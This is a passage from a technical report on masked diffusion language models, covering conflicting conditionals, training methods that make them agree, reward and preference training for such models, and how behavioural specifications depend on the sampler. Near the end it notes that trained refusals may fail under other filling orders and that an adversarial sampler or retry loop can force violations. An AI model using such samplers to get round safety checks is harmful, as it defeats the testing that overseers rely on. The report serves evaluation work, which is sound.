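This comparison changes several things at once. In diffusion mode, the network receives a whole block of partly random tokens and settles about 20 tokens per pass. In autoregressive mode, it receives only the text so far and predicts one token. The autoregressive answers were also about 30% longer on average, which may have helped with mathematics. The 15-point difference on AIME therefore measures the effect of switching modes, and only part of it may be due to the order in which tokens are generated.

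## Training experiments that try to make the conditionals agree

Choosing a better unmasking rule doesn't stop the network's conditionals from conflicting. Researchers have also tried to reduce the conflicts during training by learning fewer conditionals, penalising disagreement, or deriving every conditional from one shared model. The first two approaches leave some conflict. A shared model can in theory remove it entirely, but the main experiment covers only images and their labels.

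### Training fewer conditionals

An any-order model learns many more conditionals than it needs. In *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) argued that this hurts accuracy because a network of limited size has to spread its capacity over all of them. Their method, MAC, keeps only one way to compute the probability of each set of tokens. It predicts the last token in the set from the others, then repeats this with the remaining tokens.

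In the two-token example, MAC drops the prediction of A with B visible and keeps the other three: A with nothing visible, B with nothing visible, and B with A visible. This cuts the number of free probabilities from six to four, one more than a joint distribution has. For a text of 250 characters, MAC needs less than a hundredth as many combinations of target and visible positions as a full any-order model.

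The loss looks like that of ordinary masked training. If e is the set of visible positions in a text of length L, it is

−(average over e) of (1 / (L − |e|)) × Σ log q(x_i | x_e)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i. MAC differs in how it chooses e. It draws each set in proportion to how often its calculations use that set, then gives extra weight to larger sets so that the network generalises better. One pass predicts every hidden token, so the loss still includes some predictions that MAC doesn't need.

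Shih and colleagues compared MAC with an ordinary any-order model trained for the same number of epochs. They used Text8, a collection of text from Wikipedia, and two sets of small images. The scores are bits per character or colour value, and lower is better:

| Data | Whole example, ordinary | Whole example, MAC | Random subset, ordinary | Random subset, MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
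| CIFAR-10 | 2.86 | 2.81 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| ImageNet32 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 2.10 | 2.08 |

A Transformer trained only from left to right scored 1.35 on Text8, so MAC closed more than half of the gap. Dropping conditionals accounts for only part of the gain. It helped slightly on its own, as did reweighting the contexts, and the two together helped more. MAC also scores whole texts from left to right, while the ordinary model uses random orders, and left-to-right order may be easier for English.

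These scores measure accuracy, and MAC does not guarantee that the conditionals agree. Suppose the network in the example had learned that B is "yes" with probability 0.2 when nothing is visible. It would still give "yes yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.2 gives 1.5 as the probability that A is "yes" given that B is "yes". Shih and colleagues acknowledge that conditionals computed this way can exceed one.

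### One order for each prompt

*Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (Guo and Ermon, 2025) applied the same idea to generation. Its any-subset models accept a prompt whose tokens can be anywhere in the text, and always fill the gaps from left to right. For a text of L tokens, a model therefore has 2^L distributions to learn, one for each set of prompt positions, instead of one for each of the L! orders.

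Every prompt now has a single distribution over completions, but the distributions for different prompts can still conflict. With the conditionals from the two-token example, a program given neither token fills in A first, then B, and the two agree 60% of the time. If a user supplies B, the program fills in only A, and the two agree 90% of the time.

Fixing the order also lets the model correct the errors of parallel filling. The program drafts several tokens in one pass, then uses a second pass to compute the probability that each would have had if the program had filled the gaps one at a time. It accepts a drafted token with probability

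min(1, one-at-a-time probability / draft probability)

and redraws the first token it rejects. In the example, half the drafts agree, and the program accepts all of these. When the tokens disagree, it accepts B with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and otherwise changes B to match A. The tokens therefore agree in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the texts, exactly as when the program fills A first. Uncorrected parallel filling gives 50%.

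Guo and Ermon fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 model with 110 million parameters, and hid 95% of the tokens in passages from Wikipedia. Filling in a passage took 16.5 seconds with drafting and 18.2 seconds one token at a time, and drafting did not measurably change the output distribution. A version trained on code solved 38.6% of the problems in a code-infilling test, close to the 40.7% solved by DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model about 60 times as large.

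The fine-tuned XLNet covered more prompts but did worse than the original when only one sentence was missing from a five-sentence story. Its word-overlap score with the true sentence was 13.1, against 14.4 for the original. When three sentences were missing, the fine-tuned version scored 18.0 and the original 7.7. Guo and Ermon explain that training on a wider range of gaps splits the network's capacity among more tasks.

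*Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) takes a related approach, training diffusion language models on the patterns of gaps that a chosen or learned order produces. The loss has one term for recovering hidden tokens and another for any mismatch between the order in which training hides tokens and the order in which generation reveals them. This method brings training closer to generation, but it doesn't force predictions from different orders to agree.

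### Penalising disagreement

A penalty can act on disagreement directly. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2023), in *Generative Marginalization Models*, trained a second network to output the probability of any partly filled text in a single pass. Writing p for this network and q for the usual conditionals, the penalty for adding token x_i to a set of visible tokens is

(log p(visible) + log q(x_i | visible) − log p(visible and x_i))²

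If the penalty is zero everywhere, every order gives a text the same probability.

For data such as text and images, Liu and colleagues first train the conditionals as in other any-order models, then hold them fixed and train p to fit them. All the conflicts between the conditionals therefore remain, and p is a compromise between them. In the two-token example, the best fit for each text is its exponentiated ELBO, so the four probabilities add up to 0.935 instead of one. Like the Arnold–Gokhale method, this looks for the single set of probabilities closest to the conditionals, but a network can learn it from samples without a table of every text.

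The new model matched the ordinary any-order model's likelihood on all three data sets, at 1.48 bits on Text8, 2.88 on CIFAR-10 and 3.60 on ImageNet32. Liu and colleagues computed these figures from the conditionals, which they had trained in the ordinary way, so the match doesn't show that conditionals can be made to agree without lowering likelihood. The benefit is speed, with a batch from Text8 taking 0.005 seconds to score instead of 41. The extra training was modest, at 25 epochs after the first 800 on CIFAR-10 and three after the first 16 on ImageNet32.

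The remaining mismatch on both image sets averaged about 0.3 in log-probability, or a factor of 1.35 in probability. The new scores were also less reliable than the ordinary conditionals on unfamiliar data. In a test that paired a drug molecule with a molecule of another type, both from families not seen in training, the new scores identified the drug 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the ordinary conditionals.

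The penalty can change the conditionals only if both networks train together. Liu and colleagues trained them together on problems where a formula scores each example and there are no training data. On a physics model with 100 yes/no variables, the result was 0.80 bits per variable, close to the 0.79 for a model trained in one fixed order. Small penalties worked best. Large penalties made the networks agree quickly, but the networks then fitted the target less well.

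For diffusion language models, Kim proposes a penalty on the gap between two filling orders, but warns that it could require a lot of computation and suppress useful differences between directions. Measuring the gap for one pair of tokens takes three passes, one with both tokens hidden and one with each visible in turn, while ordinary training needs only one. Kim's paper is theoretical and doesn't test how much the penalty would reduce conflicts in a trained model.

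In some related methods, "consistency" means something else. *DELA* (2026) scores a text from a diffusion model by hiding one token at a time and checking how well the model recovers it. A high score means the text fits the model's predictions, even if those predictions conflict with one another. The paper proves that matching all the full conditionals of the data recovers the right joint distribution, but the proof assumes that the model's conditionals are compatible.

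Shared parameters can link some predictions without a training penalty for disagreement. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied a one-layer network. When it learns to recover a name from "___ is B", it stores a link from B to that name that doesn't depend on their positions, so the link also helps with "B is ___". Jeon and colleagues prove that the part of a training step that strengthens this link also lowers the loss for the reversed sentence, at least for small steps. Experiments with LLaDA and Dream fit this explanation. But in both sentences the model predicts the same name from B, so the result doesn't imply that predictions of A from B agree with predictions of B from A.

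### Deriving both directions from one model

If a model computes every conditional from one joint distribution, its conditionals must agree, but Emerson's trade-off implies that no method can do this quickly for every kind of distribution over long texts. *Joint Flow Matching* (McAlister and Szymanski, 2026) computes conditionals from a joint distribution in the simpler case of an image and its label.

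The model is a flow, a network that assigns a velocity to every point. Following the velocities turns random noise into an image, and following them backwards turns the image into noise. Joint flow matching also moves the label, but in the opposite direction, from a real label to noise while the image goes from noise to a real image. Running the flow forwards from a label and image noise generates an image, and running the same flow backwards from an image and label noise classifies the image.

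The loss is the average of

‖v_image − (image − image noise)‖² + ‖v_label − (label noise − label)‖²

where v_image and v_label are the network's velocities at a random point on the straight line between the two ends. No term compares generation with classification. McAlister and Szymanski prove that the two are conditionals of one joint distribution if the flow carries the starting distribution exactly onto the ending one. The reason is that each run pairs one label with one image, and running the flow backwards recovers the same pairs.

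A trained flow meets this condition only approximately. The proof also assumes continuous labels, but the main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten separate classes. The model classified 90.7% of test images correctly, and its confidence was off by about 6 percentage points on average. Its images were worse than those of specialised generators, with an FID of 33.55 (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better). McAlister and Szymanski attribute this to using one model for both tasks. They show examples of generated images that the model then classifies, but give no overall measure of how closely classification and generation agree.

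Extending this to a language model would be a large step because a text of L tokens requires predictions for every pattern of gaps, whereas an image and its label require only two conditionals.

### Whether agreement is worth the price

A model's conditionals can agree with each other and still be wrong about the data. The half-trained network described earlier gave a match 60% in both directions, although the tokens agreed in 90% of the data. The network in the running example could become compatible by returning to that state. Joint flow matching has the same weakness. A flow that moved images and labels independently could satisfy the condition in the proof, but its images would not depend on the requested label, nor its classifications on the image. In a simple test with two continuous variables, McAlister and Szymanski found faint clusters that appeared in both directions but were absent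 from the data.

Making the conditionals agree also doesn't fix every error. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (2026) describes "mode blindness", in which a model predicts hidden tokens almost perfectly but is still wrong about the joint distribution, as in the earlier example where "no no" was three times too common relative to "yes yes". This occurs even when all of the model's conditionals come from one joint distribution.

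An alternative is to fix one generation order, which gives a single joint distribution without retraining. Any-order training may be a waste for someone who only uses one order. *Unlocking Any-Order Generation in Pretrained Autoregressive Image Models* (2026) reports that an any-order image model trained from scratch needs about three times as much training as a fixed-order one. Adapting an existing fixed-order model reduces this to about 1.25 times in total.

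But a fixed order gives up direct infilling, one of the main reasons to use a masked model. Suppose the order is A then B, and a user supplies "yes" for B. The joint distribution gives "yes" for A a probability of 0.6, while the network directly predicts 0.9. Using the network's prediction means departing from the chosen joint distribution, but infilling from that distribution is as impractical for long gaps as infilling with an autoregressive model.

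Tests can also disagree when the order for generation is fixed. A tester might score whole texts from left to right and then probe the model by hiding single words. In the example, the scores imply 60% agreement, while a probe of A gives 90%. Taguchi points out that a masked model has no preferred order, so such scores have no common reference unless the tester chooses one. Making the conditionals agree would provide that reference, so it is more useful for a model that people probe and use for editing and infilling than for one that only continues prompts.

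It is less clear whether agreement also improves the answers. *Tractable Transformers for Flexible Conditional Generation* (2025) scored 2,000 five-token sequences in all 120 orders with SEDD, an earlier diffusion language model, and found widespread disagreement. The paper links this to a common weakness in such models, which can write well without a prompt but do worse when they have to fit text around one. Both problems could come from poor predictions for patterns of gaps that were rare in training. If so, training more on those patterns would help with both, while penalising disagreement might make the poor predictions agree without improving them.

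## Training experiments with rewards and preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to give answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This training raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others, so it requires computing those probabilities. Researchers have tried several ways to do this for diffusion language models, but most compute something other than the probability under the sampler in use.

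### Why training needs the probability of an output

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer x to a prompt c, and a program gives the answer a reward R(x). The reward depends on the finished text, so it can't be differentiated with respect to the network's parameters. Training relies on this identity instead, where π(x | c) is the probability of the answer under the current policy:

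gradient of the average reward = average of [R(x) × gradient of log π(x | c)]

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. For each token, it multiplies this difference by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Limits on the ratio and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the updates small.

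Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its loss is

−log σ(β × [log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) + log π_ref(y⁻)])

where π_ref is the starting model, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

An autoregressive model gives the log-probability of a whole answer, log π, in one pass. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a diffusion model, computing log π requires an intractable sum over unmasking paths. DUEL avoids the sum when the unmasking rule is deterministic, but it needs one pass per step. At two tokens per step, a 256-token answer takes 128 passes, and training would have to compute gradients through all of them.

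In the running example, suppose the program fills A first and the reward is 1 when A and B agree and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6. The exact log-probability is log q(A) + log q(B | A), so training with it raises the probability that B matches a visible A. Substitutes for the exact log-probability that take less compute can train other conditionals.

### One pass with independent tokens

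Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, applied GRPO to LLaDA-8B using the substitute for an answer's log-probability that takes the least compute. After the model writes an answer, they mask all of it, run the network once and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. They also mask a random 15% of the prompt at each update. This variation acts as regularisation and let them make 12 or even 24 updates per batch of answers, where the usual limit is about two.

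The sum is the exact log-probability for a sampler that fills the whole answer in one pass from the partly hidden prompt. Zhao and colleagues' sampler works through blocks of 32 tokens and, at each step, fills the two positions where the model's predictions are most confident. They therefore collect rewards from one induced distribution and compute gradients for another.

In the example, this method scores "yes yes" as log 0.5 + log 0.5 and never uses the prediction of B from A. If every conditional had its own parameters, the updates would cancel on average and agreement would stay at 60%. A real network computes all its conditionals from shared parameters, so training its predictions for an empty answer also changes its predictions for a half-written one, and the gains from d1 depend on this effect.

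With 256-token answers, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 37.2% on MATH500 (harder mathematics problems) and from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Supervised training on 1,000 worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, brought the scores to 81.1%, 38.6% and 32.0%. Zhao and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the best result, which probably overstates the trained models' accuracy a little.

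Later papers criticise the estimate. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) objects that it misses correlations between positions. *DiFFPO* (2025) points out that it leaves out the tokens already filled in, which the network conditions on. The paper treats the problem as off-policy learning, where one policy produces the data and another learns from them.

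### Differences between ELBOs

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA with DPO on 350,000 pairs of answers. They replaced each of the four log-probabilities in the loss with an ELBO, so their target is the distribution from random-order generation.

In the example, the ELBO of "yes yes" exceeds that of "yes no" by

½ log(0.6 / 0.4) + ½ log(0.9 / 0.1) = 1.30

Raising the probability that A matches a visible B from 0.9 to 0.99 would widen this margin by 1.2, but it would not help a program that fills A first. Training would normally change both conditionals. If the log-odds of a match rise by 1 in each direction, agreement rises from 60% to 80% when A is filled first and from 90% to 96% when B is filled first. The loss constrains only the average over orders, so the improvement in any particular order depends on the network.

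Zhu and colleagues consider the gap between the ELBO and the exact random-order log-probability negligible for a well-trained model. The conflicts Taguchi measured in LLaDA make this less certain, although part of the gap should cancel when the loss subtracts the starting model's ELBO.

Their main concern is noise, because a program can afford only a few random patterns of hidden tokens per answer. Noise makes the gradients less reliable, and it also biases the loss because log σ is a curved function. With n_t hiding rates and n_y patterns at each rate, the variance of an ELBO estimate is

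V_t / n_t + V_y / (n_t × n_y)

where V_t is the variance between rates and V_y the average variance within a rate. For a fixed number of patterns, it is therefore best to draw a new rate for each one. Zhu and colleagues also use the same patterns for the trained model and the starting model, so that much of the noise cancels. They tested each choice:

| Patterns per ELBO | Variance of the margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
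|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one rate | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, each at its own rate | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, each at its own rate | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, not shared between the models | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Lower variance usually came with better scores, but the two were only loosely related. Without shared patterns, the variance was about a thousand times as high, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the score on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to open-ended requests, was the highest.

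With eight patterns, training raised LLaDA's score from 78.6% to 83.3% on GSM8K, from 62.2% to 66.2% on IFEval and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard. The MATH score hardly changed, and the MMLU-Pro score fell from 37.0% to 35.7%.

Zhu and colleagues chose the answer length and block size separately for each model and benchmark. On HumanEval, LLaDA worked best with one block of 512 tokens and LLaDA 1.5 with blocks of 32. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of network and sampler, each at its best setting. LLaDA 1.5 scored highest when generating in blocks on all nine main benchmarks, so none of its scores on them comes from the unrestricted random order that the loss targets.

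*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains LLaDA with ELBOs in place of log-probabilities, but uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

### Complementary masks

A random mask leaves some of an answer's tokens visible, and those tokens get no score. Shansan Gong and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with coupled-GRPO, which they used to train DiffuCoder, a code model with 7 billion parameters. The method makes two copies of each answer and hides in the second exactly the tokens visible in the first, so the network predicts every token once, usually with part of the answer visible. *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gong's group showed that pairing reduces variance, and found training faster and more stable than with unpaired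 masks. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) adds that the method avoids block-by-block decoding.

With two tokens, one copy might hide A and the other B. "Yes yes" then scores log 0.9 + log 0.6, so both matching probabilities get a training signal, unlike in d1. But a program that fills A first never uses the probability of A given B, so that signal is wasted. The scores from a single pair of copies don't correspond to any sampler either, since their exponentials add up to 1.16 over the four texts rather than 1. Averaged over many random pairs, with the weights from masked training, the score is the ELBO, so the target is again random order.

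Kim and colleagues' comparison of syntax trees included DiffuCoder before and after this training. Confidence-based rules stayed close to left-to-right structure in both versions, so training on complementary masks evidently had little effect on this.

### Credit along the actual path

Wang and colleagues' method, TraceRL, records which tokens the sampler filled at each step and scores each token in the context it was filled in, instead of using random masks. When the sampler fills A first, the score is log q(A) + log q(B | A), as the exact method requires. For any deterministic rule, the total matches the DUEL score, so TraceRL trains the distribution its own sampler induces.

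To save passes, TraceRL can merge neighbouring steps and score their tokens as if the program had filled them together. For a Dream-based code model, it merged eight steps at a time, so the training target was a sampler that fills more tokens in parallel than the real one. The reward arrives only at the end, so it doesn't show which steps helped. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward from partial answers, which made training steadier. On the same problem, *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) notes that branching into alternative continuations locates the important steps, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of branches.

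In a supervised experiment, training on the right contexts improved accuracy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Dream-7B on 2,000 worked solutions, using the same amount of computation for each masking method. Accuracy on MATH500 was 45.1% with random masks, 52.6% with masks that moved through the text in blocks, and 54.4% with masks that followed the model's own preferred order. The gain was smaller for SDAR-4B, which writes in blocks of four tokens, because the order can differ little within such small blocks. Its accuracy was 71.3% with masks that followed its preferred order and 70.4% with random masks within blocks.

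In reinforcement learning, TraceRL also did better than random or complementary masks for SDAR on mathematics and the Dream-based model on programming. On MATH500, with the same sampler used in training, it raised SDAR-4B from 67.4% to 71.8% and SDAR-8B from 70.7% to 75.5%.

### Making the unmasking rule part of the trained policy

Scoring tokens along the actual path still misses one way to increase the reward. Suppose the program fills the most confident position first and breaks the initial tie in favour of A, for an average reward of 0.6. If the network gave "yes" for B a probability of 0.51, the program would fill B first and the average reward would rise to 0.9. The gradient does not reflect this, because the program never uses that prediction of B when it fills A first.

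Raajesh and colleagues replace the fixed choice of position with a random one. The program draws a token for every gap, gives each gap a score and keeps a gap's token with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ is a temperature. If it keeps several tokens, it draws the gaps one after another without replacement. The log-probability of a path then has a term for each choice of position and each token, and the gradient has both parts. They give an example in which the token part of the gradient is zero in a direction that increases the reward.

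In the two-token case, the program initially chooses each order half the time, which gives 75% agreement. Paths that begin with B receive an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for paths that begin with A, so the position term favours B.

How the network can express this preference depends on the score. If the score is the log-probability of the drawn token, the network can favour B only by making its prediction for B more certain, for instance by nearly always predicting "yes". Learning a better order would then make the texts less varied. In their main experiments, Raajesh and colleagues use the largest raw score at each gap. All the raw scores at a gap can rise by the same amount without changing the token probabilities, so the network can in principle learn an order without changing what it predicts.

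They trained LLaDA-8B and compared it with versions trained by other methods. These are the percentages of problems solved with 512-token answers, where the third row uses a path-based method that scores only the tokens:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 79.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 40.4 |
| d1 | 81.3 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| Tokens along the path | 84.8 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 50.9 |
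| Tokens and positions | 87.1 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 53.4 |

Scoring both positions and tokens gained 2.3 to 3.3 points over scoring tokens alone. Some of this gain may come from choosing positions at random, which Raajesh and colleagues also do during generation.

Others leave the token network alone and put the rule in a separate one. Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, added a network with about 50,000 parameters that gives each gap a probability of being filled next. Its loss is the average, under those probabilities, of the penalties that the token network receives at each gap, so it learns to pick gaps where the token network is likely to be right. With the token network frozen, it gave these results on Sudoku and on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle:

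| Rule | Sudoku | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3% | 87.2% |
| Highest confidence | 18.7% | 86.9% |
| Largest margin | 91.5% | 88.3% |
| Learned | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Training both networks together raised 3-SAT to 90.6% and left Sudoku about the same. On Sudoku, the margin rule, which needs no training, already gave most of the improvement over random order.

This loss measures only the next step. In the running example, the penalties for A and B are equal when both are hidden, so training doesn't teach the rule to start with B, even if the tokens agree in 90% of the data and starting with B would reproduce the data exactly. A reward for agreement would distinguish the two orders, but reinforcement learning has to generate many texts to detect the difference.

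In *Where-to-Unmask*, Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a better order of filling gaps could improve results. At each step, they chose the gap where the probability of the correct token most exceeded that of any other token, and filled it with the model's most likely token. LLaDA-8B solved 84.5% of GSM8K this way, compared with 60.5% under the ordinary margin rule, and its Sudoku score rose from 11.0% to 99.5%. Most of the benefit came from the early steps. These scores are not a realistic target, because the rule uses the correct answer to avoid gaps where the model would make a mistake. They then trained a planner to imitate the ranking without using the answer, and report that it beats the usual confidence rules.

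Rules can also have trainable settings. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes Co-GRPO, which treats the schedule for revealing tokens as part of the action and trains it together with the network.

A token network lacks a factor for positions, and a learned rule supplies it. Mohamud and colleagues' training spreads the policy over two networks, while Raajesh and colleagues put both parts of the policy into one set of weights. In either case, the program still sets the number of tokens per step, the temperatures and the answer length. Anyone with the weights can also run them under a different rule.

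Training can also change how an untrained rule behaves. At the same confidence threshold, the sampler for SDAR-4B filled an average of 2.28 tokens per step on MATH500 before TraceRL and 2.63 after it. The network had become more confident, so the unchanged rule chose different sets of positions.

### Changing the sampler after training

Few of these experiments test a trained model under a sampler that differs from the one in training, and the differences they do test are modest. The clearest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues. During training, their sampler filled every position with confidence above 0.9 and drew tokens at a temperature of 1. They tested the models with this sampler and with another that fills a fixed number of positions per step and always picks the most likely token. The gains over the original SDAR models, in percentage points, were:

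| Benchmark | 4B, same sampler | 4B, other sampler | 8B, same sampler | 8B, other sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| LiveBench | 2.8 | −1.1 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| **Average** | **2.9** | **2.3** | **5.0** | **5.1** |

Nearly all the improvement carried over, with one exception on LiveBench. But both samplers favour confident positions within blocks of four tokens, so the order can't have changed much.

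Changing the block size had a larger effect. SDAR-4B, trained with blocks of four, fell from 67.4% to 60.2% on MATH500 when it generated text in blocks of eight. TraceRL training with larger blocks raised its score to 67.7%. *T\** (2026) builds on this use of TraceRL by gradually enlarging the blocks.

Zhao and colleagues changed only the answer length. They trained with answers of 256 tokens and also tested 128 and 512. These are the gains from reinforcement learning alone, in percentage points:

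| Task | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| MATH500 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Countdown | 12.5 | 11.8 | 21.1 |
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | 1.9 | 3.7 | −3.0 |
| MBPP | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The mathematics and puzzle gains held up at both new lengths, while the programming gains shrank or disappeared at 512.

The results for LLaDA 1.5 also depend on the test settings. Its gain over LLaDA on GSM8K was 4.7 points when Zhu and colleagues tuned the sampler for each model. When Raajesh and colleagues compared the models at fixed lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, the gains were 0.9, 3.3 and 2.1 points. On MATH500, LLaDA 1.5 did slightly worse than LLaDA at the two shorter lengths. Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K prompts also included four solved examples, while Raajesh and colleagues' included none, so the sampler may explain only part of the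 difference.

The benchmarks in these experiments measure mathematics, programming, puzzles and instruction following. Refusals of harmful requests could carry over between filling orders differently from these skills, and a model that learns to refuse under one order may not refuse under others. Of the methods above, training over random masks comes closest to covering every order, and Zhu and colleagues' preference data included a small share of safety examples. But a model can behave well on average over orders and still behave poorly in some of them. A developer who wants refusals to hold in any order would have to test several orders separately.

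## What a behavioural specification can refer to

A requirement such as "A and B agree at least 80% of the time" has to apply to some distribution over texts. An autoregressive model supplies one. For a masked model whose conditionals conflict, there are five candidates:

- the network's separate conditionals
- the stationary distribution of repeated resampling
- the compatible joint distribution nearest to the conditionals
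- the distribution that one named sampler induces
- the set of distributions that all permitted samplers induce

Ideally, a specification would refer to something unique that testers could compute or sample from. That thing should change only slightly when the network changes slightly, and it should describe the text that users get. None of the papers discussed so far compares the candidates on these criteria. The comparison is original to this report, as are the worst-case specification, the bound on forbidden tokens and the discussion of temperature below.

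| Candidate | Unique? | How to get it | Effect of a small change in the network | Text it describes | A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conditionals | Yes | One pass each | Small | Single gaps | 90% or 60% |
| Stationary distribution | For one redrawing schedule | Long runs | Can be large | Resampled text | 75% at equal rates |
| Nearest joint distribution | For one measure of distance | Infeasible beyond a few tokens | Can be large | None in use | 75% with equal weights |
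| One named sampler | Yes | Run the sampler | Depends on the rule | That sampler's output | 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% |
| All permitted samplers | For one list of samplers | Test or search | Small if all orders are permitted | All permitted output | A range |

### Comparing the candidates

The network fully determines its conditionals, but they imply different rates of agreement, 90% when B is visible and 60% when A is visible. A developer could instead require each token to match the other with probability at least 0.8 whenever the other is visible. The example fails this test because B matches a visible A with probability only 0.6. A network that passed would produce agreement at least 80% of the time under any program that fills one token at a time, because the second token is always filled with the first visible. A program that fills both at once could still produce agreement only 50% of the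 time.

Resampling has one stationary distribution for any given redrawing schedule, but changing the schedule can move agreement from 75% to 80%, so whether the example passes can depend on the schedule. Slow mixing also makes the distribution hard to sample from. Sana and colleagues looked for a formula to approximate it. Their preliminary attempts ranked texts by how often they occur but got the frequencies wrong.

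The nearest joint distribution also depends on how much weight each conditional gets. It is infeasible to compute for texts of normal length, and people who use a masked model never see text sampled from it.

The stationary distribution and the nearest joint distribution can both change sharply when the network hardly changes. The joint distributions P and Q compared earlier have full conditionals that differ by at most 0.001, yet "yes yes" makes up about 50% of the texts in P and 25% in Q. When conditionals are compatible, the stationary distribution and the nearest joint distribution are the same, so if a network's conditionals changed from P's to Q's, the probability of "yes yes" would fall by about 25 percentage points in both.

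A sampler that fills each gap once is more stable than resampling, provided that its order doesn't depend on the network's predictions. Suppose that in every context, the old and new conditionals differ by at most δ in the probability they give to any set of tokens. Replacing the old conditionals with the new ones one draw at a time changes the probability of any property of the finished text by at most δ per draw, or Lδ in total for a text of L tokens. Resampling has no such limit because its stationary distribution reflects an unlimited number of draws. The limit is weak for long texts, since with 1,000 tokens and a δ of 0.001 it equals 1, which rules out no change.

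Confidence-based rules don't have even this guarantee. As in the earlier reward example, raising the initial probability that B is "yes" from 0.50 to 0.51 can reverse the order and make agreement jump from 60% to 90%. A program could avoid the jump by choosing positions at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with confidence. Agreement would then stay near 75%.

For most specifications, the distribution from a named sampler is still the best choice. Anyone can sample from it by running the program, and it is what users of that program get. Its main limitation is that a model can meet the specification under that sampler and violate it under another.

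### The worst permitted sampler

A specification can cover several samplers by requiring even the worst of them to comply. If S is the set of permitted samplers, the requirement becomes

min over s in S of P_s(A and B agree) ≥ 0.8

If S contains the two orders, the minimum is 0.6 and the network fails. Adding a random choice between the orders doesn't change the minimum, because its 0.75 is the average of their results. The same is true of longer texts, because a rule that picks positions at random is a mixture of deterministic rules, and at least one of those does no better than the mixture. Adding a sampler that fills both gaps at once lowers the minimum to 0.5.

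If S includes every order, the minimum also avoids the jumps that confidence-based rules cause. When the initial prediction for B rises to 0.51, the confidence rule switches from one order to the other, but both were already in S, so the minimum stays at 0.6.

For programs that fill one gap at a time, the minimum has an exact formula. Let W(v) be the lowest probability of compliance that any rule can reach from a partly filled text v. For a finished text, W is 1 if the text complies and 0 if it doesn't. For any other text,

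W(v) = min over hidden positions i of Σ_t q(x_i = t | v) × W(v with t at position i)

In the example, W is 0.6 once A is visible and 0.9 once B is visible, so it is 0.6 at the start. For texts of normal length, there are far too many partly filled texts to calculate W.

A tester can instead search for a bad sampler, for instance by training an unmasking rule to maximise the rate of violations. Mohamud and colleagues' method of learning a separate rule could be a starting point, with a different objective. The compliance rate of any permitted sampler is an upper limit on the minimum, so the network fails if even one sampler falls below 80%. Passing under a thousand samplers does not rule out failure under another.

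A developer whose network fails the specification can retrain it or permit fewer samplers. Raising the probability that B matches a visible A from 0.6 to 0.8 would be enough when the gaps are filled one at a time, in either order. It would not be enough when both are filled at once, because the tokens then match 80% of the time only if they are predictable on their own. If they are equally predictable, both must favour the same value, and each must take it about 89% of the time. Forbidding parallel filling avoids this loss of variety, but a company can enforce that rule only if it runs the model as a service rather than releasing the weights.

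The permitted set also needs a limit on retries. A program that regenerates the text until A and B disagree uses only the network's own conditionals but nearly always ends with a violation.

### Requirements that hold under every sampler

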